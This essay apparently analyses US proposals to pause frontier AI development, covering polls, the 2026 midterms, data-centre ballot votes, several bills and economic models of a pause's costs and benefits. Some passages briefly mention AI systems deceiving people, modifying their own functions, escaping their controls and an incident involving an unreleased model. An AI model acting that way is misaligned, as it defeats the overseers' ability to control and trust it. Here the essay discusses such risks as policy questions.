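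In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,118 people about the argument that superintelligence would be better in American hands than in Chinese ones. It worded the argument five different ways, and Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that a majority rejected it every time. In the same poll, 63% said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. The poll only loosely resembled a proper test of wording, which would give different versions of a question to random halves of the same sample. Five similar results still make it less likely that one loaded phrase was responsible, though the institute, which has a position on the matter, commissioned all five.

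None of these questions asked whether people would accept a pause if it meant a specific loss, such as waiting a year longer for a cancer drug. The AP-NORC poll gives some idea of people's priorities. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said so about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. People rated each aim separately, so they could have called all of them important, but many didn't.

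Voters agree much less about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to do it, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Yet in the 2023 poll, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. So a politician who promises to slow AI down can claim the support of most voters, but has weaker evidence that they would support doing it through a particular federal agency.

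There is less evidence from other countries. Axios cites a KPMG study from early 2023 in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate it ranged from 45% in Britain to 86% in China. Deliberative exercises, in which people hear evidence before giving their views, have mostly dealt with questions other than a pause. Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen residents in 2024 to discuss AI's place in Europe, and Taiwan consulted several hundred citizens that year about fraud and false information online. Legislators would learn more from a panel that heard both sides on a training moratorium than from another telephone poll.

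### What the midterms decided

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, who write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy".

The main evidence for this mandate is an NBC News exit poll. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Other accounts describe the issue as "AI and data centers", so it is unclear how many of these voters were thinking about AI models and how many about a building site near their homes. Voters could also call more than one issue crucial. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) notes that about a third of those who gave either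 answer were Republicans, and cautions that exit polls have methodological limits.

CBS News (2026) concluded from its own exit poll that the election was "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and that the economy hurt his party most. A second CBS News report, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), says that data centres mattered to over half of voters but were not the most crucial issue. The result therefore gives Democrats good reason to think that restraining the AI industry won't lose them votes. It is much weaker support for any particular law, and hardly any candidate asked voters to endorse a limit on training compute. One exception was William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan and called for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

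### The votes on data centres

Voters also decided on dozens of local measures about data centres. Reported totals differ, mostly because they date from different times or cover different things.

National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives a final count of 41 measures in ten states on 3 November, with 40 results in favour of limits. On election night, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) could confirm only 33 of those. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* listed 33 measures as passed and another six as likely to pass, out of 45, with five places still to report. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites larger figures from Ballotpedia, which cover the whole year and include at least 50 measures, with 47 decided and 46 of those in favour of limits.

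That leaves a disagreement between totals of 41 and 45. Rosebud Consulting's count of 44 successful restrictions and one failure, reported in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), matches Engadget's total of 45. The lists may be based on different definitions of a data-centre measure. Some of the Ohio votes, for example, were recalls of officials who had supported data centres, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), and one list could easily include these while another left them out. Either way, only one measure failed on each complete count, and about 98% of the decisions favoured limits.

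The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, which voted down a rule requiring public hearings before officials approved large industrial projects. A data centre was already under way there, and Trish writes that local leaders persuaded voters that restrictions would cost the town revenue.

Elsewhere, a range of measures passed by large margins. Many Midwestern towns capped electricity demand at 25 megawatts per site. A measure in Maine imposed a 180-day moratorium, and one in Kansas banned for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, about three-quarters of voters approved outright bans on data centres.

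These votes are weak evidence of how voters view AI research. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey in which 1,000 adults explained their views on local data centres in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of the answers, harm to the quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Someone who objects to noise and water use may not mind if the same model is trained in the next county, which may well happen after a local ban. WVXU expects most Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction to go ahead.

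Opposition to data centres does have some connection to a pause in AI development. The CBS exit poll found that people who think AI does more harm than good, which is most voters, also oppose having a data centre nearby, and enough local caps would eventually limit computing power. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* reports that the senator introduced a bill in March to halt the construction of AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed an AI law. Such a halt would slow the growth of computing power but leave companies free to train whatever they liked in existing data centres. It would also help the owners of those data centres. National Law Review notes that they face less new competition when local limits make it harder to build more capacity.

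### A pause and a ban in one bill

According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538.

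The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause "advanced" AI, which The Standard (2026) describes as generally meaning any system trained with at least 10^25 operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at half their rated speed would take about three weeks to do that much computing. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly twice the threshold, so the pause would apply to models that would have been unremarkable by 2026, as well as to all frontier models. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year, which would keep it from becoming obsolete as training methods improve.

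During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Existing products could stay on sale, and Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. But a ban on modifying models, taken literally, would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous fault, so a pause law should make an exception for repairs.

The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules, a condition close to the one David Manheim proposed in 2023. A president could therefore shorten the pause by staffing the department quickly and approving lax rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. Even without bad faith, new agencies can be slow to fill. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, got its first Senate-confirmed director three years later.

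The definition of superintelligence is the weakest part of the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published in early September, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could have tried to apply that definition to models already on sale. By the time Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, an AI had to exceed human abilities in most domains or be able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to their press release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

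The bill also restricts what it calls precursor characteristics. These include an AI system's ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Crowell & Moring also lists the ability to accelerate AI research among the criteria. Anthropic's models already write most of the company's code, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on how much acceleration the department considered too much.

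That uncertainty matters because the penalties are severe. People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare this with the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though it is easier to know whether one is building a nuclear weapon.

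Neither bill has advanced since it was introduced and sent to committee, the Senate version to Commerce and the House version to Oversight. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Support for the bills' approach is also less solid than support for taking some kind of action. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and wants a deal with China to end the AI race, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

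### An emergency brake and a speed limit

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by contrast, would let AI development continue by default. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. The provision most relevant to a pause is an emergency power that would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring.

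Because the power covers internal use, it could have applied to something like the Hugging Face incident, in which the model responsible had never been released. But it probably would not have, because a secretary would have had to call the incident the start of an imminent catastrophe, and by Amodei's own account the damage was minimal. A danger that builds up over several generations of models may not look imminent until it is too late for an order to help.

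Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) notes that the bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years, which has made it unpopular with some safety advocates. This is a serious drawback if the commerce secretary doesn't want to use the emergency power, because states could not act instead. Trahan has been rewriting the bill since the election. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and require companies to disclose and audit their work on recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

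On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest account of how these would work. Regulators could block a model's release, training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

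The speed limit is the most original proposal. When a company finished training a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one, which would give people time to study it. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

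Even if AI became so good at research that training a successor took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait about six. But the wait would not limit how much each generation improved on the last. The company could keep using its older models for research during the wait, and four very large improvements a year could still be dangerous. A company might also avoid the wait by releasing many slightly better models to its researchers, none of them "much more capable" than the last. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each new model with the last one that had completed its wait.

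Amodei's fifth principle, pacing, would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. Pacing targets the danger more directly, but a regulator would have to judge a model's capability before anyone had trained it. The essay leaves an agency to set the thresholds and suggests no values.

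| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, plus all superintelligence | Large frontier developers | Frontier companies |
| What triggers a stop | The law itself | The commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | A much more capable model, or one that outpaces safety |
| What ends it | A staffed department with safety rules; never, for superintelligence | Presumably, the risk is no longer imminent | 60 to 90 days, unless extended; for thresholds, better safety |
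| Who checks | A federal department with scientific advisers | Independent auditors, with the secretary deciding on orders | Government or licensed testers, embedded evaluators and an agency |

Judged by the conditions for a legitimate pause, the Sanders and Casar bill is the clearest about what would trigger a pause but the worst on how it would end. The FRONTIER Act is the narrowest of the three, but a stop would depend on one official's judgement. Amodei's waiting period comes closest to a short pause that ends automatically, though the agency's power to extend it would need a limit. American courts can normally set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, which would give companies some protection under any of these plans, but a lawsuit could easily outlast a 60-day wait.

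Amodei's new essay also addresses one complaint about his first, that it left out product liability. He now says obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. But in the passage thezvi quotes, companies would pay when they fail to "exercise reasonable care". This negligence standard is much milder than the strict liability in the worked example.

Anthropic has put a version of the plan into practice. It has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, the company also waits 14 days before using it in research on future models. Amodei is asking Congress to impose a wait four to six times as long as the one his company accepts today. Fear of losing ground to rivals is enough to explain the difference, and it is the usual argument for a law. Diario TI notes that he describes the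 company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The plan has critics on both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. thezvi, who would go further than Amodei, doubts that the risk reports and tests would be effective, since a reluctant company could follow the letter of the rules without following their intent. He also says that laboratories have not given their embedded evaluators full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

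Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until there are federal safeguards. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want developers to keep a working "kill switch" that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use. On 4 December there was still no consensus on which ideas could become law, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

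### The president's answer

Trump has consistently opposed all of this. His Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome" regulation, according to The Standard, and rules out requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model. He has relied on voluntary arrangements instead. An order he signed in June created a process through which developers can show new models to the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September he signed the White House accord with the heads of six companies. The accord leaves room for later regulation, though Trump talks about "self-policing".

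His public statements go further. In September he called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium, saying "we will lose our edge to China", but added that companies were free to slow down.

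Trump also claimed to have "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies already. He could prosecute a company that broke into someone else's computers, but he would probably need a new law from Congress to impose a general halt on training, for the constitutional reasons in the last section. An executive order can bar federal agencies from requiring licences, but it can't stop Congress from requiring them by law.

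Because the president was elected, his opposition carries democratic weight, but his election does not show what voters think now. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI, although few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

### Two mandates and a slow Congress

From January, Trump and the Democratic majority in Congress will both be able to say that voters elected them to do what they are doing. Whoever has the better claim, a bill needs both houses and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote of each house to override his veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Even to send him a bill, they would usually need 60 Senate votes to end debate, including at least four Republicans.

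A bill to stop frontier training would have trouble winning the votes of 11 Republican senators. Incident reports, audits and perhaps a narrow emergency power might attract more Republican support. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, is sponsoring a bill with a Democrat that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI, and more than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. The need for Republican votes makes Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act risky. The rewrite improves the bill from a safety advocate's point of view, but could drive away the Republican co-author who gave it a plausible chance of becoming law.

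Even if a bill passed, its enforcement would depend on officials who answer to Trump. They would have less room to do nothing if the law set a fixed threshold than if it required the commerce secretary to make a finding first. States may also act before Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. A state can't bind laboratories elsewhere in the country, but a strict law in California would reach several of the most important ones.

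If Congress and the president can't agree, companies carry on as before, which suits whoever wants no restrictions.

A new campaign called Irreplaceable argues that the slowness of Congress is a reason for a pause. In early December it began a seven-figure effort to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good legislation. This makes sense because a moratorium is easier to write than a full system of regulation. It needs little more than a threshold, an end date and a penalty. But Congress would still have to pass it, and the slow part is usually getting enough members to agree. They may find it harder to agree on a halt than on audits.

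The nuclear freeze campaign is a mixed precedent. In November 1982, eight of the nine states that held a referendum on a freeze voted for it. The House passed a non-binding resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected the idea, and President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in 1984. The freeze never happened, though the campaign may have made arms control talks more attractive to his government.

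A slow legislature is also a reason to include a sunset clause. If the pause continued until Congress voted to lift it, the same delays that let AI outpace the law would keep the pause in force after the reasons for it had gone. But a sunset clause could let the pause lapse during an unrelated budget dispute, just when researchers have found something alarming.

Because Congress is slow, it would probably do better to give an agency a narrow emergency power in advance, as the FRONTIER Act does, so that it doesn't have to pass a new law in the middle of a crisis. The law would have to define the trigger clearly enough that a reluctant secretary couldn't ignore it, and any order would have to expire unless Congress renewed it. Such a bill is more likely to attract Republican votes than a general halt, although Trump could still veto it.

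## How much progress would a pause cost?

A pause would give legislators and safety researchers more time, but it would also delay the benefits of stronger AI. The value of what people would give up in the meantime is the pause's opportunity cost, which could include medical treatments, higher incomes and faster science. The size of the loss depends first on what the pause would stop.

### What stops and what continues

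A frontier pause would stop companies from training models more capable than today's. Hospitals, programmers and drug companies could keep using the models they have, and would probably get better at it. Factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor, so existing AI models may still offer years of gains.

A lot of scientific AI also needs much less computing power than a frontier chatbot. ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill starts at ten times that figure, so it would not cover such a model, but ESM3 would be right at the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Whether a pause affects computational biology therefore depends on the threshold.

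A pause would mainly delay work that only a stronger general model could do, such as running a long research project with little help. Amodei's forecast that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years must rely largely on models that don't exist yet. If researchers discover a drug a year later, patients will usually get it a year later too, however long the clinical trials take. The exception is when other promising drugs are already waiting for trials, because the new drug would have had to wait anyway.

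A pause could also discourage work that it doesn't forbid. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. A pause with vague limits or no clear end might similarly deter investment in AI research that remained legal.

### The cost in lives and income

About 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026) uses the daily figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to argue that the world without advanced AI is not safe. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, a pause that delayed this by one year would lead to about six million more deaths.

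In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers the possibility that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years. US consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the faster growth would be worth about $3,200 per person after one year. If a pause delayed the whole acceleration by a year, people would from then on be about 7% poorer than without the pause, for as long as the fast growth lasted.

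These are estimates of what AI might do. Economists have measured the losses from slowing nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but they cannot measure the losses from delaying AI models that don't exist.

Delay could also save lives. If a pause reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 83 million people on average. A reduction of three-quarters of a percentage point would save about as many people as AI could by preventing every death on Earth for a year. This comparison counts only people alive now and treats all deaths as equally bad.

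### A break-even calculation

Suppose a future without a catastrophe is worth 1 and a catastrophe leaves nothing. If the chance of catastrophe is p, going ahead is worth 1 − p on average. A pause reduces the chance by d but costs a share c of the future's value, so pausing is worth (1 − p + d)(1 − c). That is more than 1 − p when

d > c(1 − p)/(1 − c).

With a 10% chance of catastrophe and a cost of 2%, d must be more than about 1.8 percentage points. The pause would have to reduce the risk from 10% to about 8.2% to be worthwhile. Other values give these minimum reductions, in percentage points:

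| Cost of the pause (c) | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 2% | Cannot pay | 1.84 | 1.02 |
| 10% | Cannot pay | Cannot pay | 5.56 |

In three cases, even a pause that removed all the risk would do no more good than harm. A pause can be worthwhile only if the share of the future's value it sacrifices (c) is smaller than the chance of catastrophe (p). Someone who thinks that chance is 1% should therefore reject any pause that sacrifices 2% of the future's value, even if it would make AI perfectly safe.

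The number of percentage points by which a pause must reduce the danger is roughly proportional to its cost. That number depends less on p, but a higher p makes the reduction much easier to achieve, because it is a smaller share of the danger. A pause that costs 2% must remove 18% of the danger when p is 10%, but only 2% of it when p is 50%.

People who agree about the danger can still disagree widely about c. If humanity could flourish for another million years, a one-year delay takes away about a millionth of that future, and almost any reduction in risk would justify it. Bostrom made an argument of this kind in 2003. A year's delay matters far more to people who are alive now, because some of them will die during it.

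### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a well-behaved superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. That would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it at once increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

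That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not pay. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results:

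| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long pause isn't worthwhile if safety research hardly reduces the danger, or if it removes the danger quickly. The longest pauses are justified when the danger is great and research reduces it slowly.

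Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In a version of the model that includes this effect, the best pause often starts after somebody has built artificial general intelligence but before they release it widely, and lasts between a few months and a few years. He would often speed up the work before that point. This counts against a pause today, unless current models are already similar enough to the dangerous ones that studying them provides much of the same benefit.

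The results depend on how much people care about the distant future. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once. If people also discount the future by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years, because the centuries of extra life count for less.

The model also overstates the harm of a short pause. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at 2.5%, which gives the right average lifespan if the risk of death is the same at every age. But most people are young, and only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. For a one-year delay, his rate makes c about 2.4%, while the real rate makes it about 0.7%. If p is 10%, using the real rate means the pause must reduce the risk by 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of 2.2. This correction matters less for longer delays because the people waiting grow old.

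Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* objects more broadly that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, and that most people would refuse such gambles if asked. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's analysis suggests that this consent would be hard to get, because people's interests differ by age and health. An 85-year-old might die during a five-year delay, while a healthy teenager could wait much longer. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future people to later work.

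### Extra wealth and extra years

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In his simple model, each year of using a powerful AI raises consumption by g and ends the world with probability δ. People should continue as long as a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is worth less than g/δ. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times yearly consumption. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, so people should keep using the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

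How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Jones measures it with a number, γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption grows by a factor of | Total risk of extinction |
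|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

A person with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. People for whom the value of extra wealth falls faster (a γ of 2 or 3) would stop AI development after a few years of growth, because more wealth adds little to an already comfortable life. If the annual risk of extinction (δ) is 2% instead of 1%, people with any of these three preferences should stop immediately.

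With Jones's figures and a γ of 2, a year of life gives an average American 6 units of well-being today and could never give more than 7, however rich people became. Someone with these preferences would not accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, even in exchange for infinite consumption. Under log utility, well-being has no ceiling, so infinite consumption could justify any risk short of certain extinction, as Houlden (2024) explains in a summary of *The AI Dilemma*.

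Jones finds that even cautious people, with a γ of 3, should accept about a 25% risk of an AI disaster if AI would halve death rates. This is because extra years of life do not lose their value as quickly as extra money, and it makes little difference to a person whether they die of cancer or in an AI disaster. The strongest argument against a pause is therefore that it could hold back major medical treatments, which could reduce well-being in rich countries far more than becoming slightly less rich would.

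Jones bases his figures on Americans. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so they may reasonably accept more risk. A pause that mainly reflected the preferences of rich countries could be too long for poor ones.

Jones describes his values for δ as "completely made up", and the change from 1% to 2% shows how much the results depend on them. The simple model also leaves out safety research. People can choose how long to use the AI but can't make it safer, so the model cannot show the main benefit that advocates expect from a pause.

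*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what reducing the danger would be worth. At the value of life usually used in the United States, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. In most of the cases the paper examines, spending at least 1% of national income every year on reducing the risk would be justified, even without counting future generations. A pause is one way of spending that money, but its advocates would have to show that it reduces the risk more cheaply than paying for more safety research.

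### Learning before using, or by using

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a reason to adopt a new technology slowly even when it is probably safe. In their model, each part of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and some industries that have switched may be unable to switch back. People become more confident that there won't be a disaster as time passes without one, so it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do least harm.

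An industry should switch when the immediate gain is larger than the expected loss. If the technology suits all industries equally well, the condition is

N − O > μλη[O/(ρ − g₀) + (h − 1)N/(ρ − g₁)].

O and N are the yearly outputs of the old and new technologies, which grow at rates g₀ and g₁, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. μ is the current belief that the new technology is disastrous, λ is how quickly the disaster would arrive, and η is the chance that the industry could not switch back. A disaster causes harm equal to h times the new technology's output.

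Suppose the new technology produces 20% more than the old and grows at 3% a year instead of 1%. People discount the future by 5% a year and see a 10% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, and half of the industries that switched would be stuck with the new technology. An industry with an h of 1 should then switch immediately, while one with an h of 1.5 should wait about 20 months.

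Surprisingly, in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, if the new technology grows at 4% a year instead of 3%, the more dangerous industry should wait about three and a half years to adopt it. A technology that improves faster would also do more damage if it went wrong, and because most of its benefits are in the future, a short delay loses relatively little.

Private companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. Taxes that differ by industry could correct this. If governments cannot set such taxes, they can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

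The argument assumes, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge, that people learn about the danger equally fast however widely they use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans assumes instead that they learn by using it. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner and is often better than delay, especially when adoption is easy to reverse. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, concludes that the case for a pause rests on what people would learn during it. If they would learn nothing, only very serious worries could justify one.

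Which assumption is more realistic depends on the danger. A school can find out whether a chatbot harms its pupils' learning only by letting some of them use it, and it can stop if the results are bad. But before releasing a model, researchers can test whether it tries to escape its controls, and a serious escape might be impossible to reverse.

Both models are about using a technology, while a frontier pause stops companies from developing stronger versions. During such a pause, people could keep learning from the AI they already use, as Gans recommends, before the next generation arrives. But experience with today's AI may not reveal the dangers of much stronger systems.

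### Why nobody has measured the benefit

The break-even calculation depends on d, which nobody has measured. There have been no AI catastrophes to count, and no country has paused frontier AI development. Researchers can measure how often a model deceives its users in a test, but they do not know how much a better score reduces the chance of disaster. Amodei believes an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk", but he gives no figure.

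*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a new model around this unknown, covering the same period as Gan's earlier one. In it, a regulator wants to keep the monthly danger near 1% while delaying development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. Without safety research, the final AI model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers must halve the danger nearly six times.

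If a laboratory used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and all the halvings together would take about 17 months. The regulator can allow 30 months, with 18 for development at full speed and 12 for delay. Safety research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less productive, the regulator has to accept more danger or a longer delay.

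If safety research is productive enough for the plan to work, a laboratory can cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% by working only on safety at first and then following its original development schedule. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, partly because the laboratory stops serving them at the beginning. If that were the only loss, the break-even formula would require the chance of catastrophe to fall by only 3.7 percentage points, and it falls by 67. But the 75% is a judgement, and people who think the danger is 5% would be giving up a similar amount of value for a much smaller reduction in risk.

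Gan also separates two kinds of danger. One comes from having a model in use and grows with time. The other comes from training a stronger model that nobody understands yet. A pause stops the second kind while it lasts, but not the first, because existing models stay in use. Development at half speed goes through the same dangerous steps over a longer period, so it is safer only if researchers use the extra time to learn something.

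Anthropic's delay of its next training run and its 14-day waits before using new models for research could provide some early evidence about d. If the company published the faults its researchers found in each week of waiting, outsiders could see whether the researchers were still finding serious ones at the end. That would show whether longer waits were likely to be useful, though it would not give a probability of catastrophe.

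### Could a pause make AI more dangerous?

Some critics think d could be negative. One of their arguments is that safety researchers need strong models to study, which was Amodei's objection to the 2023 proposal. If researchers could learn far more from the models of 2027 than from today's, a pause would deprive them of the most useful models to study.

Amodei no longer thinks this is a reason to wait, because he considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A frontier pause would leave these models available to researchers. But the Sanders and Casar bill needs an exception for repairs, which should also cover safety experiments, since many involve retraining a model to see how its behaviour changes.

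During an early pause, researchers may run out of useful things to learn from the models they have, but waiting longer risks a disaster before the pause begins. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early and seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to support another when it would be more useful.

Another objection, raised by critics of the 2023 letter, is that a pause would create a compute overhang. Companies would accumulate chips and better training methods during the pause, so when it ended, capabilities might jump further than anyone had prepared for.

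Gan's assumptions make it possible to estimate the size of this jump. In his model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. If a laboratory stopped capability research for a year and then resumed it with the usual share of computing power, the laboratory would complete 18 months of normal development in about 11 months, finishing only about five months later than without the pause. The overhang therefore reduces the progress lost from twelve months to five, but it also makes the pause more dangerous, because society has seven months less to react once development resumes.

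Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much progress safety researchers make during the year. If they make a lot, a faster restart may still be safer than never having paused, but otherwise the pause will only have made development more abrupt.

A law could also prevent the jump by limiting how fast companies restart. In Gan's model, a laboratory that begins a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety or customers. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between generations would slow the restart too. These limits work less well against better training methods. Like Barnett, Bostrom worries that after a long enough pause someone could build a dangerous model on ordinary computers. This is a much stronger objection to a 20-year pause than to a 12-month one.

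He lists other ways a pause could backfire. If it exempted national security work, research might move from companies to the armed forces, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. A long pause could also leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might have reduced, such as new diseases.

### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

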